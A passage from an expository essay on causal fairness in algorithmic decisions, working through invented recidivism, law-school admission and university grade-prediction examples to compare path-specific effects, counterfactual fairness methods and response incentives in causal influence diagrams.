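Publishing the code for COMPAS would therefore answer only part of the question. It would show exactly how the score responds to a defendant's file, including whether the score changes if we edit the recorded race. But the code does not determine how the file itself would have differed if the defendant had been of another race, because that depends on the police, employers and schools.

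### Bounds

When an effect is not identifiable, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) propose removing some paths from the causal graph so that the data can determine it. Nabi and Shpitser object that this amounts to "redefining success", because a correction that is fair in a graph nobody believes may not be fair in the real world. They would rather have no method for predicting recidivism now and a better one later than a method that preserves discrimination.

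They suggest collecting data on the hidden factor if possible, or constraining a larger set of paths whose combined effect is identifiable. Constraining the larger set protects people only if all its paths change the ratings in the same direction. In the neighbourhood example, changing A from 0 to 1 along both paths lowers the share of high-risk ratings by 1/6, while the forbidden path alone either raises it or leaves it unchanged. A court that adjusted its ratings until the combined effect was zero might leave the forbidden effect in place.

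*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) keeps the same graph and question but gives a range of possible effects instead of a single value. The method groups people by how they would respond to each possible cause. For example, neighbourhood can respond to race in four ways: a person might live in a heavily policed neighbourhood whatever their race, in a lightly policed one whatever their race, in a heavily policed one only if A = 0, or in a heavily policed one only if A = 1. The data limit the shares of these four groups, and an optimiser finds the smallest and largest effects that any shares consistent with the data could produce.

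Here we can do the search by hand. Let x be the share of people who would live in a lightly policed neighbourhood whatever their race. On the forbidden path, only these people can avoid a high-risk rating, and half of them do, so the effect is

(1 − x/2) − 5/6 = 1/6 − x/2.

When A = 0, a third of people live in lightly policed neighbourhoods, so x lies between 0 and 1/3. The effect therefore lies between 0 and 1/6, and the switching and sticky models give the two extremes.

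More data would not narrow the range. The search covers every model that fits, so the range is already as narrow as the graph allows. If the court tolerated an effect of up to 0.2, its rule would pass whichever model was true, but if it tolerated only 0.05, the data could not show whether the rule passes.

Wu and colleagues assume only the causal graph and allow hidden common causes and equations of any form, so their ranges can be wide. Their method also needs variables with few values, since even a score from 1 to 10 with three yes-or-no causes can respond to those causes in 10^8 (100 million) ways.

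*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies bounds to the COMPAS scores. ProPublica had complained that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have a high score, and that white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones to have a low score. The paper finds evidence of racial bias along a spurious path, meaning that race and the score are correlated for some reason other than race affecting the score. It suggests that this bias may explain the differences in error rates. If so, no restriction on the influence of race would remove the differences, because counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness do not restrict such correlations.

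It also finds no direct path from sex to the score. It notes that adding one might help women, since other researchers had argued that women reoffend less than men with similar criminal histories. The insurer's fair rule needed a gender term for much the same reason.

### Splitting the cause

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser avoid considering one person under two values of the same cause at once by splitting the cause into components that somebody could, at least in principle, manipulate separately. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of smoking, which consists of inhaling smoke and taking in nicotine. If smoke causes lung cancer and nicotine affects health in other ways, the effect of smoking on health that bypasses lung cancer is the effect of nicotine without smoke. A trial of nicotine patches would measure this effect.

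The approach covers only paths that correspond to a separate component. For race, one component is the race that a decision maker perceives. Experimenters change it by swapping the names on identical résumés, without changing the applicants' lives. It is much harder to say what one would manipulate to change the effect of race on where people live.

Splitting race wouldn't remove the recanting witness, because both paths leave race through the same arrow to neighbourhood. We would have to split neighbourhood into, say, police patrols and local jobs. Race would then affect convictions through patrols and the rating through jobs, and the graph would have no recanting witness. This is probably the most useful response when it is possible, because researchers then know what to measure. But it requires that patrols could change without changing jobs, and that no unrecorded factor affects both.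 Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, note that this approach agrees with the original definition of path-specific effects only when there is no recanting witness.

### Replacing the witness with a stranger

Another response is to take the witness's second value from a different person. Gong and Zhu's own proposal changes the information that travels along the chosen path and computes the result from an independent copy of the background variables. In the neighbourhood example, people with A = 0 would keep their own neighbourhood, but their convictions would come from a stranger with A = 1. The person and the stranger would both have lightly policed neighbourhoods in 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 of pairs, so the court would rate 8/9 of people as high risk. This answer is the same in both models and experiments can determine it, but it is a different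 quantity from the original definition's, which is 1 in the switching model and 5/6 in the sticky one.

Díaz (2023) developed this idea into the "recanting twin", a random draw from the same distribution as the witness. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, examine how well the twin effects match the original ones. The twin effect for the forbidden path compares two versions of the person's own convictions, while the court sees a stranger's neighbourhood, drawn from people with A = 0.

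1. With convictions from their neighbourhood under A = 0, both neighbourhoods are lightly policed with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the court rates 17/18 of people as high risk.
2. With convictions from their neighbourhood under A = 1, the probability is 2/9 and the share is 8/9.

The twin effect is therefore −1/18 in both models, while the original effect is 0 or +1/6, depending on the model. Changing race along the path through convictions would not lower anyone's rating in either model, although the twin effect implies that it makes a high-risk rating less likely.

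Le and colleagues found similar errors when they simulated 320 settings in four scenarios, all with nonlinear effects that could help some individuals and harm others. The twin effect had the wrong sign in 5% to 43% of cases, depending on the scenario, and gave the wrong ranking of paths by importance in 15% to 56%. These errors depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's values under the two treatments, which cannot be learned from any data.

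The twin effect of a path has the right sign if changing race along that path pushes everyone's outcome in the same direction, whichever race applies on the other paths. The switching model fails this condition. Changing A from 0 to 1 along the path through convictions raises some people's ratings if the court counts their neighbourhood under A = 0, but lowers other people's if it counts their neighbourhood under A = 1. The two kinds of effect are equal if the outcome is linear and the witness and the later mediator don't interact, for example if the court added points for neighbourhood and points for convictions. In the invented example, neighbourhood and convictions interact, because a conviction makes no difference to someone whose neighbourhood already earns a high-risk rating. For yes-or-no outcomes, Le and colleagues derive computable limits on how far apart the two effects can be.

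The twin method may be good enough for a health ministry that wants to know which of several mechanisms matters most in a population. It suits fairness less well, because a defendant's complaint is about how her own life would have gone, and the method replaces part of that life with part of a stranger's.

### Hidden witnesses

All of these calculations assumed that the records include the witness. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, consider the case where they don't. Suppose race also affects convictions directly, for example because police stop black drivers more often wherever they live. We want the effect of race on the rating along the path that goes directly from race to convictions, bypassing neighbourhood. If the records include neighbourhoods, we can compute this effect under standard assumptions. Race changes only on the direct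 arrow to convictions, so the neighbourhood keeps its original value and doesn't have to take two values at once.

If the records leave out neighbourhoods, Wu, Bai and Cui use two proxies that carry information about the neighbourhood. The first may also depend on race, but must be connected to convictions and ratings only through neighbourhood and race. The second may also affect the rating, but must be connected to race and convictions only through neighbourhood. If there are 20 kinds of neighbourhood, each proxy needs at least 20 possible values. The method also assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, where a person would live under one race is independent of how their convictions would respond under the other. No experiment can check this assumption, because it concerns the same person under two races.

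The method recovers only the effect along the path that bypasses the witness. The effects that run through the neighbourhood remain undetermined, as in Avin and colleagues' analysis. In the original version of the example, race affects convictions only through neighbourhood, so the method would have nothing to estimate.

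## Law-school applicants: verdicts under rival causal models

In the recidivism example, the switching and sticky models fitted the same data but implied different effects along one path. Models that fit the same data can also differ on the whole effect of a protected attribute on an individual, which counterfactual fairness restricts. Researchers have often studied this problem with a survey of American law students that Kusner and colleagues used in 2017 and several later papers reused.

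### Three strengths of assumption

The Law School Admission Council collected data on 21,790 students at 163 law schools, including each student's race, sex, grade average before law school, score on the entrance exam (the LSAT) and average grade in the first year. Kusner and colleagues wanted to predict the first-year grade, as a school might when choosing among applicants, without any influence from race or sex. They describe three ways to do this, each of which makes stronger assumptions than the one before and keeps more information about the student.

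**Level 1** uses only recorded variables that the protected attributes cannot affect. It requires knowing which variables these are, but no equations. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex affect earlier grades, exam scores and first-year grades, so Level 1 has no variables to use as predictors in this dataset.

**Level 2** postulates a latent (unrecorded) variable. Kusner and colleagues assume that every student has some amount of knowledge, which is unrelated to race and sex and raises all three results. Race, sex and chance also affect each result. The researchers infer the probable values of each student's knowledge from the student's record, then predict the first-year grade from knowledge alone.

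**Level 3** assumes that each result is the sum of a part due to race and sex and a personal remainder, called the error term:

GPA = b + (effect of race) + (effect of sex) + ε.

If students of a certain race and sex average 3.1, a student with 3.4 has an ε of 0.3. The predictor uses only these remainders, one for earlier grades and one for the exam. This relies on the strong assumption that the student would have kept the same 0.3 with a different race.

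The table gives each predictor's root-mean-square error, which measures how far a typical prediction misses. The second column comes from *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which used 20,412 of the students, treated only race as a protected attribute, and added a predictor that predicts the same grade for everyone.

| Predictor | Error, Kusner and colleagues | Error, Ma and colleagues |
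|---|---|---|
| All variables, including protected ones | 0.873 | 0.896 |
| All variables except protected ones | 0.894 | 0.909 |
| Fair, Level 3 | 0.918 | – |
| Fair, Level 2 | 0.929 | 0.932 |
| Same grade for everyone | – | 0.952 |

None of these predictors is very accurate, which makes the accuracy lost by requiring fairness look small. By Ma and colleagues' figures, the unconstrained predictor explains about 11% of the variation in first-year grades and the fair one about 4%, so the constraint removes more than half of the predictive power.

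Kusner and colleagues also tested the two unfair predictors by treating the Level 2 model as the truth and generating counterfactual students from it. Both predictors' outputs changed with race but hardly at all with sex, because sex had almost no effect on grades or exam scores in the fitted model. A different model could have led to a different verdict. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments on every variable, and call any such model provisional.

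### Two models that fit the same data

In this invented example, applicants belong to group 0 or group 1, and each group has three equally common kinds of applicant. The table shows the exam score each kind would get.

| Kind of applicant | Score in group 0, both models | Score in group 1, uniform model | Score in group 1, mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 160 | 155 | 150 |
| Second | 155 | 150 | 155 |
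| Third | 150 | 145 | 145 |

In the uniform model, belonging to group 1 lowers everyone's score by 5 points. In the mixed model, it lowers the first kind's score by 10 points and the third kind's by 5, and leaves the second kind's unchanged. This could happen if the first kind benefit greatly from coaching that only group 0 can afford, while the second kind do equally well without it.

No data can distinguish the two models, because both give the same distribution of scores in each group, even if an experiment could assign people to groups at random. In each model, a third of group 0 score 160, a third 155 and a third 150, while a third of group 1 score 155, a third 150 and a third 145.

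Suppose a law school applies the Level 3 correction, adding 5 points to the scores of group 1, and admits anyone who reaches 160. An applicant from group 1 who scored 155 gets in. In the uniform model, this applicant would have scored 160 in group 0 and also been admitted, but in the mixed model they would have scored 155 and been rejected. The rule is counterfactually fair to everyone in the uniform model, while in the mixed model the decision depends on group for two thirds of applicants. If we treat the model and the rule as a single program, as Teuber and Beckert did for the insurer, the program satisfies noninterference with the uniform model and violates it with the mixed one.

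The two models differ only in the correlation between the scores one person would get in each group, which Silva called ρ. In the uniform model ρ is 1, and in the mixed model it is 0.5.

Another rule is fair only in the mixed model. It admits only applicants who scored 160 in group 0 or 150 in group 1, so it rejects those in group 1 who scored 155. An admissions office would find this absurd, but that is not evidence about which model is true.

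### Fairness across a list of models

Russell, Kusner and colleagues, in *When Worlds Collide* (2017), try to make one predictor fair under several models at once, but exact fairness soon becomes too demanding. In the example, a rule that is fair in both models has to treat the first and second kinds of applicant alike, though it can still reject the lowest scorers in each group. If we add a third model, in which applicants who score 160 in group 0 would score 145 in group 1, the lowest scorers must get the same decision as everyone else, so the school has to admit everybody or nobody. Russell and colleagues make the general point that as the list of models grows, eventually only constant predictors are fair in all of them.

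They therefore allow the prediction to change a little. A predictor f satisfies their condition, called (ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness, if for every person

P(|f(X_{A←a}, a) − f(X_{A←a′}, a′)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

so that changing the attribute moves the prediction by more than ε with probability at most δ. The δ is there for models like Level 2, which involve chance, so that the same student could have several counterfactual records. In the example, predicting "score, plus 5 for group 1" meets the condition in both models with ε = 5 and δ = 0.

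Russell and colleagues train a predictor by generating counterfactuals from each candidate model and penalising changes in the prediction larger than ε. They use the weakest penalty that keeps the change within ε for 95% of individuals in every model. For the law-school data, which they restricted to black and white students, the candidates were the Level 2 and Level 3 models of Kusner and colleagues. The predictor became less accurate as they reduced ε.

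The protection a given ε offers is hard to judge without knowing how widely the predictions vary. Halving every prediction in the example would halve ε to 2.5 without changing the order of any two applicants. On the law-school data, an unconstrained predictor that explains 11% of the variation makes predictions with a standard deviation of roughly 0.3, so an ε of 0.3 would let race move a student's prediction by about one standard deviation.

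A simpler approach would average the fair predictors for the different models, weighting each by how likely its model is. Russell and colleagues reject this because the average could be unfair to someone in every model. Their own method needs counterfactuals only during training, so a school could apply the finished predictor to ordinary records.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that the method still needs a finite list of known candidate models, whereas someone who doesn't know the causal model usually has only data. This is a fair criticism of the paper's claim to learn a fair predictor "without knowing the true causal model". The method makes more sense for a dispute between parties who each have a model, such as expert witnesses in a discrimination case, because the predictor can be approximately fair under each party's model.

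### A budget for hidden causes

A model can also be wrong because it leaves out a common cause. Suppose that in a law school's model, race affects earlier grades and exam scores, earlier grades affect exam scores, and the error terms in the two equations are unrelated. A quiet place to study might raise both grades and scores, which would make the error terms correlated.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measure how much unfairness such a hidden cause could produce. They fit the school's model and train a fair predictor on its error terms. Then they do the following:

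1. Fit a second model with the same equations, but with the correlation between the error terms fixed at some value p.
2. Use the second model to generate each student's counterfactual grades and scores.
3. Apply the original predictor to the real and the counterfactual records, and average the squared difference between the two predictions.

The correlation p cannot be estimated from the data alone, so Kilbertus and colleagues repeat the calculation for many values of p. A school can then find how strong the correlation would have to be for the unfairness to become unacceptable, and ask experts whether a correlation that strong is plausible. Statisticians have used similar reasoning since Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

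On the law-school data, unfairness rose quickly as p moved above 0, stayed fairly level between 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight error in the form of the model caused the first rise and that numerical instability caused the second. If so, much of the curve's shape has little to do with hidden causes.

They also report that the unconstrained and attribute-blind predictors were more unfair than the fair predictor at every value of p. However, they measured the unfairness of these two predictors differently, as the average squared gap between their predictions and the fair predictor's. This gap would be positive even for a predictor that differed from the fair one only by making better use of information unrelated to race, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. They found a similar pattern with the same measures in a survey of staff in Britain's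 National Health Service.

If all the equations were linear, a hidden cause of this kind would not affect counterfactual fairness. It would change how much of race's effect on exam scores appeared to run through earlier grades, but not the total effect, which is all we need to work out a student's counterfactual score. Kilbertus and colleagues find unfairness because they allow nonlinear equations. If a school permitted the path through earlier grades but forbade the direct one, the hidden cause could change the verdict even in a linear model, because the verdict would depend on how the effect is split between the two paths.

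The method also does not address the disagreement between the uniform and mixed models. In the mixed model, there is no hidden common cause, but the disadvantage of belonging to group 1 varies from person to person, which the assumption of additive errors rules out.

### When the graph is only partly known

*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) improves on Level 1 without using equations. Data can show that two variables are directly connected without showing which is the cause. For example, studying more may lead to better grades, or better grades may encourage students to study more. Algorithms that learn graphs from data therefore leave some connections without a direction, and each such graph represents a set of possible causal graphs.

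Zuo and colleagues give an efficient way to sort the variables in such a graph by whether the protected attribute affects them in every possible graph, in none, or in only some. A strict predictor uses only the variables that the attribute affects in none, while a relaxed predictor also uses those it affects in only some.

They tested both on simulated data from 100 random graphs with ten variables each. Unfairness here is the average change in the prediction when the attribute changes.

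| Predictor | Unfairness | Error |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| All variables except the attribute | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Relaxed | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| All unaffected variables, true graph known | 0 | 1.065 |
| Strict | 0 | 1.137 |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from fairness itself. Not knowing the full graph adds only 0.07 to the error.

Zuo and colleagues prove that if nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute, we can tell for certain whether each other variable is its descendant. The strict predictor then uses exactly the variables it would use if the whole graph were known. The condition often holds, since a person's salary or education cannot cause their sex.

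They applied this result to the mathematics grades of 395 secondary school students. In the graph the algorithm learned, sex affected four recorded variables: weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out with friends and study time. The strict predictor had an error of 3.509 and unfairness of 0, compared with 3.490 and 0.761 for a predictor that used all the variables. Its unfairness is zero by construction, because it uses only variables that sex does not affect in the learned graph. If the algorithm missed an arrow, the true unfairness would be higher.

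This approach would not fix the law-school predictor. If race affects every academic result on record, the predictor has none it can use, even when the causal graph is fully known.

Zuo and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden common causes and no selection bias, meaning that how people entered the data did not distort the relationships between variables. The law-school data may not meet the second assumption, because they describe students whom schools had already admitted. If schools considered both race and other strengths in admissions, the two could be correlated among students even if they were unrelated among applicants. That correlation would also undermine Levels 2 and 3, which assume that knowledge or the error terms are unrelated to race among the students in the data.

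### Learned counterfactuals

Other researchers, Ma and colleagues, train a generative model to produce counterfactual records in a method called CLAIRE. An encoder network compresses each student's record into a short summary, and a decoder network reconstructs the record from the summary and the student's race. Training pushes the summaries to have the same distribution for every race. To obtain a counterfactual, CLAIRE gives the decoder the same summary with a different race. It then trains a predictor to treat the real and counterfactual versions alike, with a penalty that discourages the predictor from relying on patterns that differ between races.

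On the law-school data, CLAIRE's error was 0.909 or 0.910, depending on the version. This matches the attribute-blind predictor's error and is lower than the 0.932 of the fair predictor built on the Level 2 model. Ma and colleagues scored fairness by the distance between the distributions of predictions under different races, where 0 means the distributions are identical. CLAIRE scored 0.018 or 0.019, the Level 2 predictor 0.019, and the attribute-blind predictor 10.093.

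These fairness scores have two weaknesses. Ma and colleagues computed them by treating the Level 2 model as true, so the scores show agreement with a model that Kusner and colleagues had postulated. And if the distributions cover all students together, as the description suggests, the score could miss a predictor that helps some individuals and harms others equally, as with the bank that granted small loans to one gender and large loans to the other.

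Ma and colleagues accept that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without a causal model. The uniform and mixed models show why this limit applies to their method. In either model, the kind of applicant has the same distribution in both groups and, together with the group, determines the score. An encoder could therefore learn either version and meet every training goal equally well. A neural network would probably learn the uniform version because it is smoother, but this tendency is not evidence about applicants.

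Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when a method uses a wrong model. In their simulation, the wrong model treated a consequence of the outcome as one of its causes. This error raised the distance between distributions from 3.07 to 3.79 for a predictor built on inferred background variables, while CLAIRE scored about 2.6. This is an easier test than the law-school problem because the error could be detected from the data. The wrong model implies that the variable is unrelated to the protected attribute, but the two are related in the simulated data.

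In *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, Kher and colleagues (2025) keep an explicit causal graph and use neural networks for its equations. They replace earlier training penalties, which they regard as proxies for counterfactual fairness, with one that enforces its definition directly. They report a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than earlier methods. If the graph is right, it makes the counterfactuals more trustworthy, but it can't settle every question about them. For example, the uniform and mixed models have the same graph, with an arrow from group to score.

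### How much error a guarantee can survive

Several recent papers assume that estimated counterfactuals will be wrong and examine which results still hold. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies counterfactual fairness to conformal prediction, in which a model outputs a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. The paper adds random noise to the background variables before generating counterfactuals, including on the law-school data. The method still reduced unfairness and was about as robust to this noise as other counterfactually fair methods. On a data set of biographies, the paper limited the noise to a much lower level because more noise led to poor performance.

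Random noise is a fairly gentle test because its errors tend to cancel out. If a school used the uniform model when the mixed one was true, it would be wrong by 5 points in the same direction about every applicant of the second kind.

*Causality-aligned Prompt Learning via Diffusion-based Counterfactual Generation* (2025) proves that if a generator can encode an image and rebuild it with an error of at most δ, its counterfactual images are also within δ of the true ones. Such a guarantee would be useful for fairness because reconstruction error is easy to measure, but the theorem holds only under conditions on the form of the true equations. Both the uniform and the mixed model reconstruct every applicant's score perfectly, so δ = 0, yet their counterfactual scores for someone in group 1 with a score of 155 differ by 5 points. At least one of them must violate the conditions, and we can't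 tell which from reconstruction error.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) generates counterfactual records and refines them through repeated self-consistency checks. It measures their quality by the share that violate known causal dependencies, and describes them as approximations that get closer to the causal truth but do not recover it exactly. A low violation rate rules out some bad counterfactuals, but both models in the example respect the known dependency of score on group, so both would have a rate of zero.

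In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) obtain a stronger guarantee by defining the counterfactual so that a person keeps the same latent variable, such as knowledge, but chance factors are drawn afresh. They prove that counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same value of the latent variable. For law students, this means that equally knowledgeable students of different races must receive the same distribution of predictions.

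Their method adjusts the output of an existing predictor, using a relative of the rank conversion that Rosenblatt and Witter recommended. With n people in the data, the bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/3), so halving it takes roughly eight times as much data. The extra error from the adjustment shrinks at the same rate.

This definition no longer depends on how a particular applicant would have scored, so the value of ρ doesn't matter. If we treated everything about the applicants in the example as chance, the school's rule would be fair in both models, because it admits a third of each group. But an applicant could not learn from this definition whether she herself would have got in. The result also depends on the latent variable, and nobody can check an estimate of a student's knowledge against its true value.

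### Guarantees and their assumptions

Only two of these remedies, Level 1 and its extension by Zuo and colleagues, hold whatever the equations are, and on the law-school data they require the same prediction for every applicant. The others let a school use applicants' results, but each relies on an assumption that the data can't confirm.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What the data cannot confirm |
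|---|---|---|
| Unaffected variables only (Kusner and colleagues, Zuo and colleagues) | Exact counterfactual fairness | No hidden common causes or selection bias distort the graph |
| Latent knowledge or additive errors (Kusner and colleagues) | Exact fairness within the model | Knowledge or error terms would stay the same if race changed |
| Several candidate models (Russell and colleagues) | Changes of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, for 95% of individuals in each listed model | The true model is on the list, or close to one that is |
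| Budget for hidden causes (Kilbertus and colleagues) | An estimate of the worst unfairness for correlations up to a chosen limit | Errors are additive and the true correlation is within the limit |
| Learned counterfactuals (Ma and colleagues) | Similar treatment of real and generated records | The generated records match what would have happened |
| Parity at each level of a latent variable (Generali Lince and colleagues) | Unfairness that shrinks at a known rate as data grow | The latent variable is the right one, and chance accounts for the rest |

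## A university's grade predictor: response incentives

In the earlier examples, somebody had already written the decision rule. A university that trains a model to predict applicants' grades instead chooses the model's input data and a measure of success, and training then searches for a rule that scores well. Before training, the university may want to know whether the best-scoring rules will depend on applicants' race or gender.

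*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) answers such questions with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs where some nodes are an agent's decisions and others are utilities, the quantities it is trained to maximise. An agent can be any system that somebody optimises, including a predictor. An arrow from a variable into a decision, called an information link, means that the agent observes the variable before deciding.

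Every variable except the decision has an equation, as in a structural causal model. A policy is the missing equation, which gives a decision for each possible record. Adding a policy gives us an ordinary structural causal model, so we can compute counterfactuals as before. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

In the university's diagram, the decision is the predicted grade and the utility is its accuracy:

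- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

The predictor observes each applicant's high school and gender, but not their race. By assumption, race affects grades only through the high school, and gender doesn't affect them at all.

### Response incentives

Suppose there are two racial groups of equal size. In group 0, 80% of applicants attended well-funded high schools, compared with 40% in group 1. Students from well-funded schools average 3.2 at university, and the others average 2.8. The policy that minimizes squared error predicts 3.2 for everyone from a well-funded school and 2.8 for everyone else.

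This policy never uses race, but its predictions respond to race. An applicant from group 1 with a prediction of 2.8 might have attended a well-funded school if they had been in group 0, which would have raised the prediction to 3.2. We can't tell which applicants this applies to. But the two groups' shares attending well-funded schools differ by 40 percentage points, so at least 40% of applicants would have attended the other kind of school if their race had been different.

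A policy responds to a variable X if, for some value of the background variables, setting X to some value changes the decision while the policy stays fixed. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced the concept. It is about which policies score best, so it doesn't require the predictor to have motives.

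A response incentive requires that every optimal policy respond to a variable, because some optimal policies may respond to it for no reason. Suppose the predictor only had to guess whether each student would pass, and men and women from one school each passed exactly half the time. Guessing "pass" for the men from that school and "fail" for the women would be optimal, but so would making the same guess for both. Gender therefore has no response incentive.

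### The graphical test

We can often rule out a response incentive from the diagram alone, without any numbers. The test has three steps.

1. Find the observations that add no information about the utility, given the decision and the other observations. Everitt and colleagues call these nonrequisite.
2. Delete the information links from those observations to the decision.
3. Look for a directed path from X to the decision. If there is none, X has no response incentive, whatever the equations are.

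The first step uses a standard criterion called d-separation, which determines whether information can travel along a path in a causal graph. If the path runs through a variable as a chain (X → W → Y) or a fork (X ← W → Y), knowing W blocks it. For example, if we know which school an applicant attended, also knowing their race doesn't help us predict their grade. If two arrows meet at a variable (X → W ← Y), the path is open only if we know W or one of its effects. Burglaries and earthquakes, for instance, are unrelated, but both can set off an alarm. If we know that the alarm is ringing, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

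In the university's diagram, the high school is informative because an open path leads from it through education and grade to accuracy. Gender's only arrow leads to the predicted grade. We hold that decision fixed, which blocks the path, so we delete the arrow.

The diagram allows a response incentive on race, because the path from race through high school to the prediction remains, but rules one out on gender, because no path from gender remains. Race and gender are both ancestors of the prediction, so under Lemma 1 of Kusner and colleagues a predictor could be unfair with respect to either, and the lemma cannot distinguish the two cases.

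The test is reliable when it rules out an incentive because there is always an optimal policy that uses only the informative observations. If X can't affect any of these observations, it can't affect that policy's decisions.

If a path remains, some equations that fit the diagram produce a response incentive. For the university, suppose race is a coin toss, the school copies race, education copies the school and the grade copies education. An accurate prediction must then copy the school, so it varies with race. The general proof is harder because an observation may be useful only in combination with others. For example, if one observation reveals the result of a coin toss and another reveals only whether that toss matched a second one, a policy needs both to work out the second result.

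But the equations might also create no incentive. If every high school prepared its students equally well, the best prediction would be the same for everyone, even though the diagram would still admit a response incentive on race.

### Removing the high school

Everitt and colleagues suggest withholding the high school from the predictor. Gender is then the only observation, and it is uninformative, so we delete its link as before. The diagram no longer admits a response incentive on either race or gender.

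In the numerical example, the optimal policy then predicts 3.04, the overall average, for every applicant. The predictions no longer help the university choose between applicants, as with the law schools whose variables all depended on race.

### Incentives and counterfactual fairness

Theorem 14 of Everitt and colleagues states that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. So if there is no response incentive, at least one optimal policy is counterfactually fair.

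If there is no response incentive on the attribute, some optimal policy never changes its decision when we change the attribute. Each individual's actual and counterfactual decisions are then the same, so the policy is counterfactually fair.

For the other direction, suppose that an optimal policy is counterfactually fair. It may still choose at random between several decisions. We construct a policy that doesn't randomise:

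1. For each record, list the decisions that the original policy makes with some positive probability. They must all be equally good, or the policy would not be optimal.
2. Put all possible decisions in a fixed order, and always choose the earliest one on the list. The new policy is still optimal.
3. By counterfactual fairness, a person's actual and counterfactual records have the same list. The new policy therefore makes the same decision for both, so there is no response incentive.

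Step 3 needs a condition that the theorem doesn't state. It works if every value of the attribute occurs and nothing in the diagram causes the attribute, as with race here. Otherwise, an optimal policy might toss a coin for an applicant who, with a different value of the attribute, would have been equally likely to face certain acceptance or certain rejection. This satisfies counterfactual fairness because the chance of acceptance is one half either way, but the lists differ and the decision can change. The problem can't arise if the optimal policies don't randomise.

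The theorem also connects incentives to noninterference. If we join a policy and its causal model into one program, as Teuber and Beckert did with the insurer's rule, the policy responds to race exactly when that program is interfering. A response incentive on race means that every noninterfering policy is less accurate than the best available one. Training for accuracy would therefore favour an interfering policy, and the university would have to impose noninterference, for example by withholding data or, as Russell and colleagues did, by penalising changes in the prediction.

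### Value of information

Value of information, an older concept from decision analysis, is easy to confuse with response incentives. A variable has value of information if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. To test for this, we add an information link from the variable to the decision and check whether the new observation is informative.

The two concepts come apart in the university's two diagrams:

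| What the predictor observes | Response incentive on race | Value of information for race |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and high school | Yes | No |
| Gender only | No | Yes |

If the predictor knows an applicant's high school, its prediction responds to race through the school. Learning the applicant's race wouldn't improve the prediction, because race affects grades only through the school. If the predictor doesn't know the school, its prediction can't respond to race, but learning the applicant's race would improve the prediction. It could then predict 3.12 for group 0 and 2.96 for group 1 instead of 3.04 for both.

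Value of information is therefore a warning that the incentive the university removed could return. If the university later adds a variable that depends on race, such as the applicant's postcode, an optimal predictor may use it as a substitute for the missing school variable.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, proposed using value of information itself as a test of discrimination. They imagine two versions of Berkeley, both of which base admission on the applicant's department. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students. The other covertly wants fewer women and uses the department as a proxy for gender. Gender affects admission along the same path in both, but it has value of information only for the second, which would like to know each applicant's gender.

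This addresses the weakness in path-specific fairness that a decision maker can abuse a permitted path. But it requires knowledge of the university's objective, which an outsider usually lacks. The method is more practical for a trained model, whose developers chose the objective.

Carey and colleagues suggest combining the two tests, so that a decision problem counts as encouraging unfairness only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. In their example, an insurer predicts accidents from a driver's address and marital status. Race affects where people live, which affects how many accidents are recorded but not how many happen. Age affects accidents but not the address or marital status. Race has a response incentive but no value of information, because the insurer already knows the address. Age has value of information but no response incentive. By the combined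 test, the insurer has no incentive to be unfair with respect to either.

I think this is too lenient. The insurer would pass even though it charges some drivers more because accidents in their area are more likely to be recorded, and race affects who lives there. The grade predictor that uses the high school would also pass, whether or not anyone considers the path through the school acceptable. Value of information shows whether an agent would benefit from knowing someone's race, but an applicant's race can disadvantage her even if nobody would benefit from knowing it.

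### Limits of the test

The university still has to test the finished model, because the results describe optimal policies and a trained model is rarely optimal. In a small training set, women may happen to have better grades than men, and the model may learn to favour women even though the diagram rules out an incentive to do so. Even perfect training might produce an optimal policy that responds to gender, even though another optimal policy would not.

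The test also can't measure how strong an incentive is. It gives the same result whether high schools differ in quality by 0.4 grade points or by 0.004, because it uses only the diagram and not the equations that made the verdicts on law-school applicants so hard to settle.

The analysis depends on having the right arrows in the causal diagram, and data may not determine them. Suppose a lender observes whether applicants have a job, and wants to know whether its predictions will respond to disability. If disability causes people to lose their jobs, there can be a response incentive on disability. If the causation runs only the other way, because unemployment damages people's health, there can't be one, since disability doesn't affect anything the lender observes. Everitt and colleagues give an abstract example in which two diagrams differ only in the direction of one arrow and produce the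 same data under every policy, but have different incentives.

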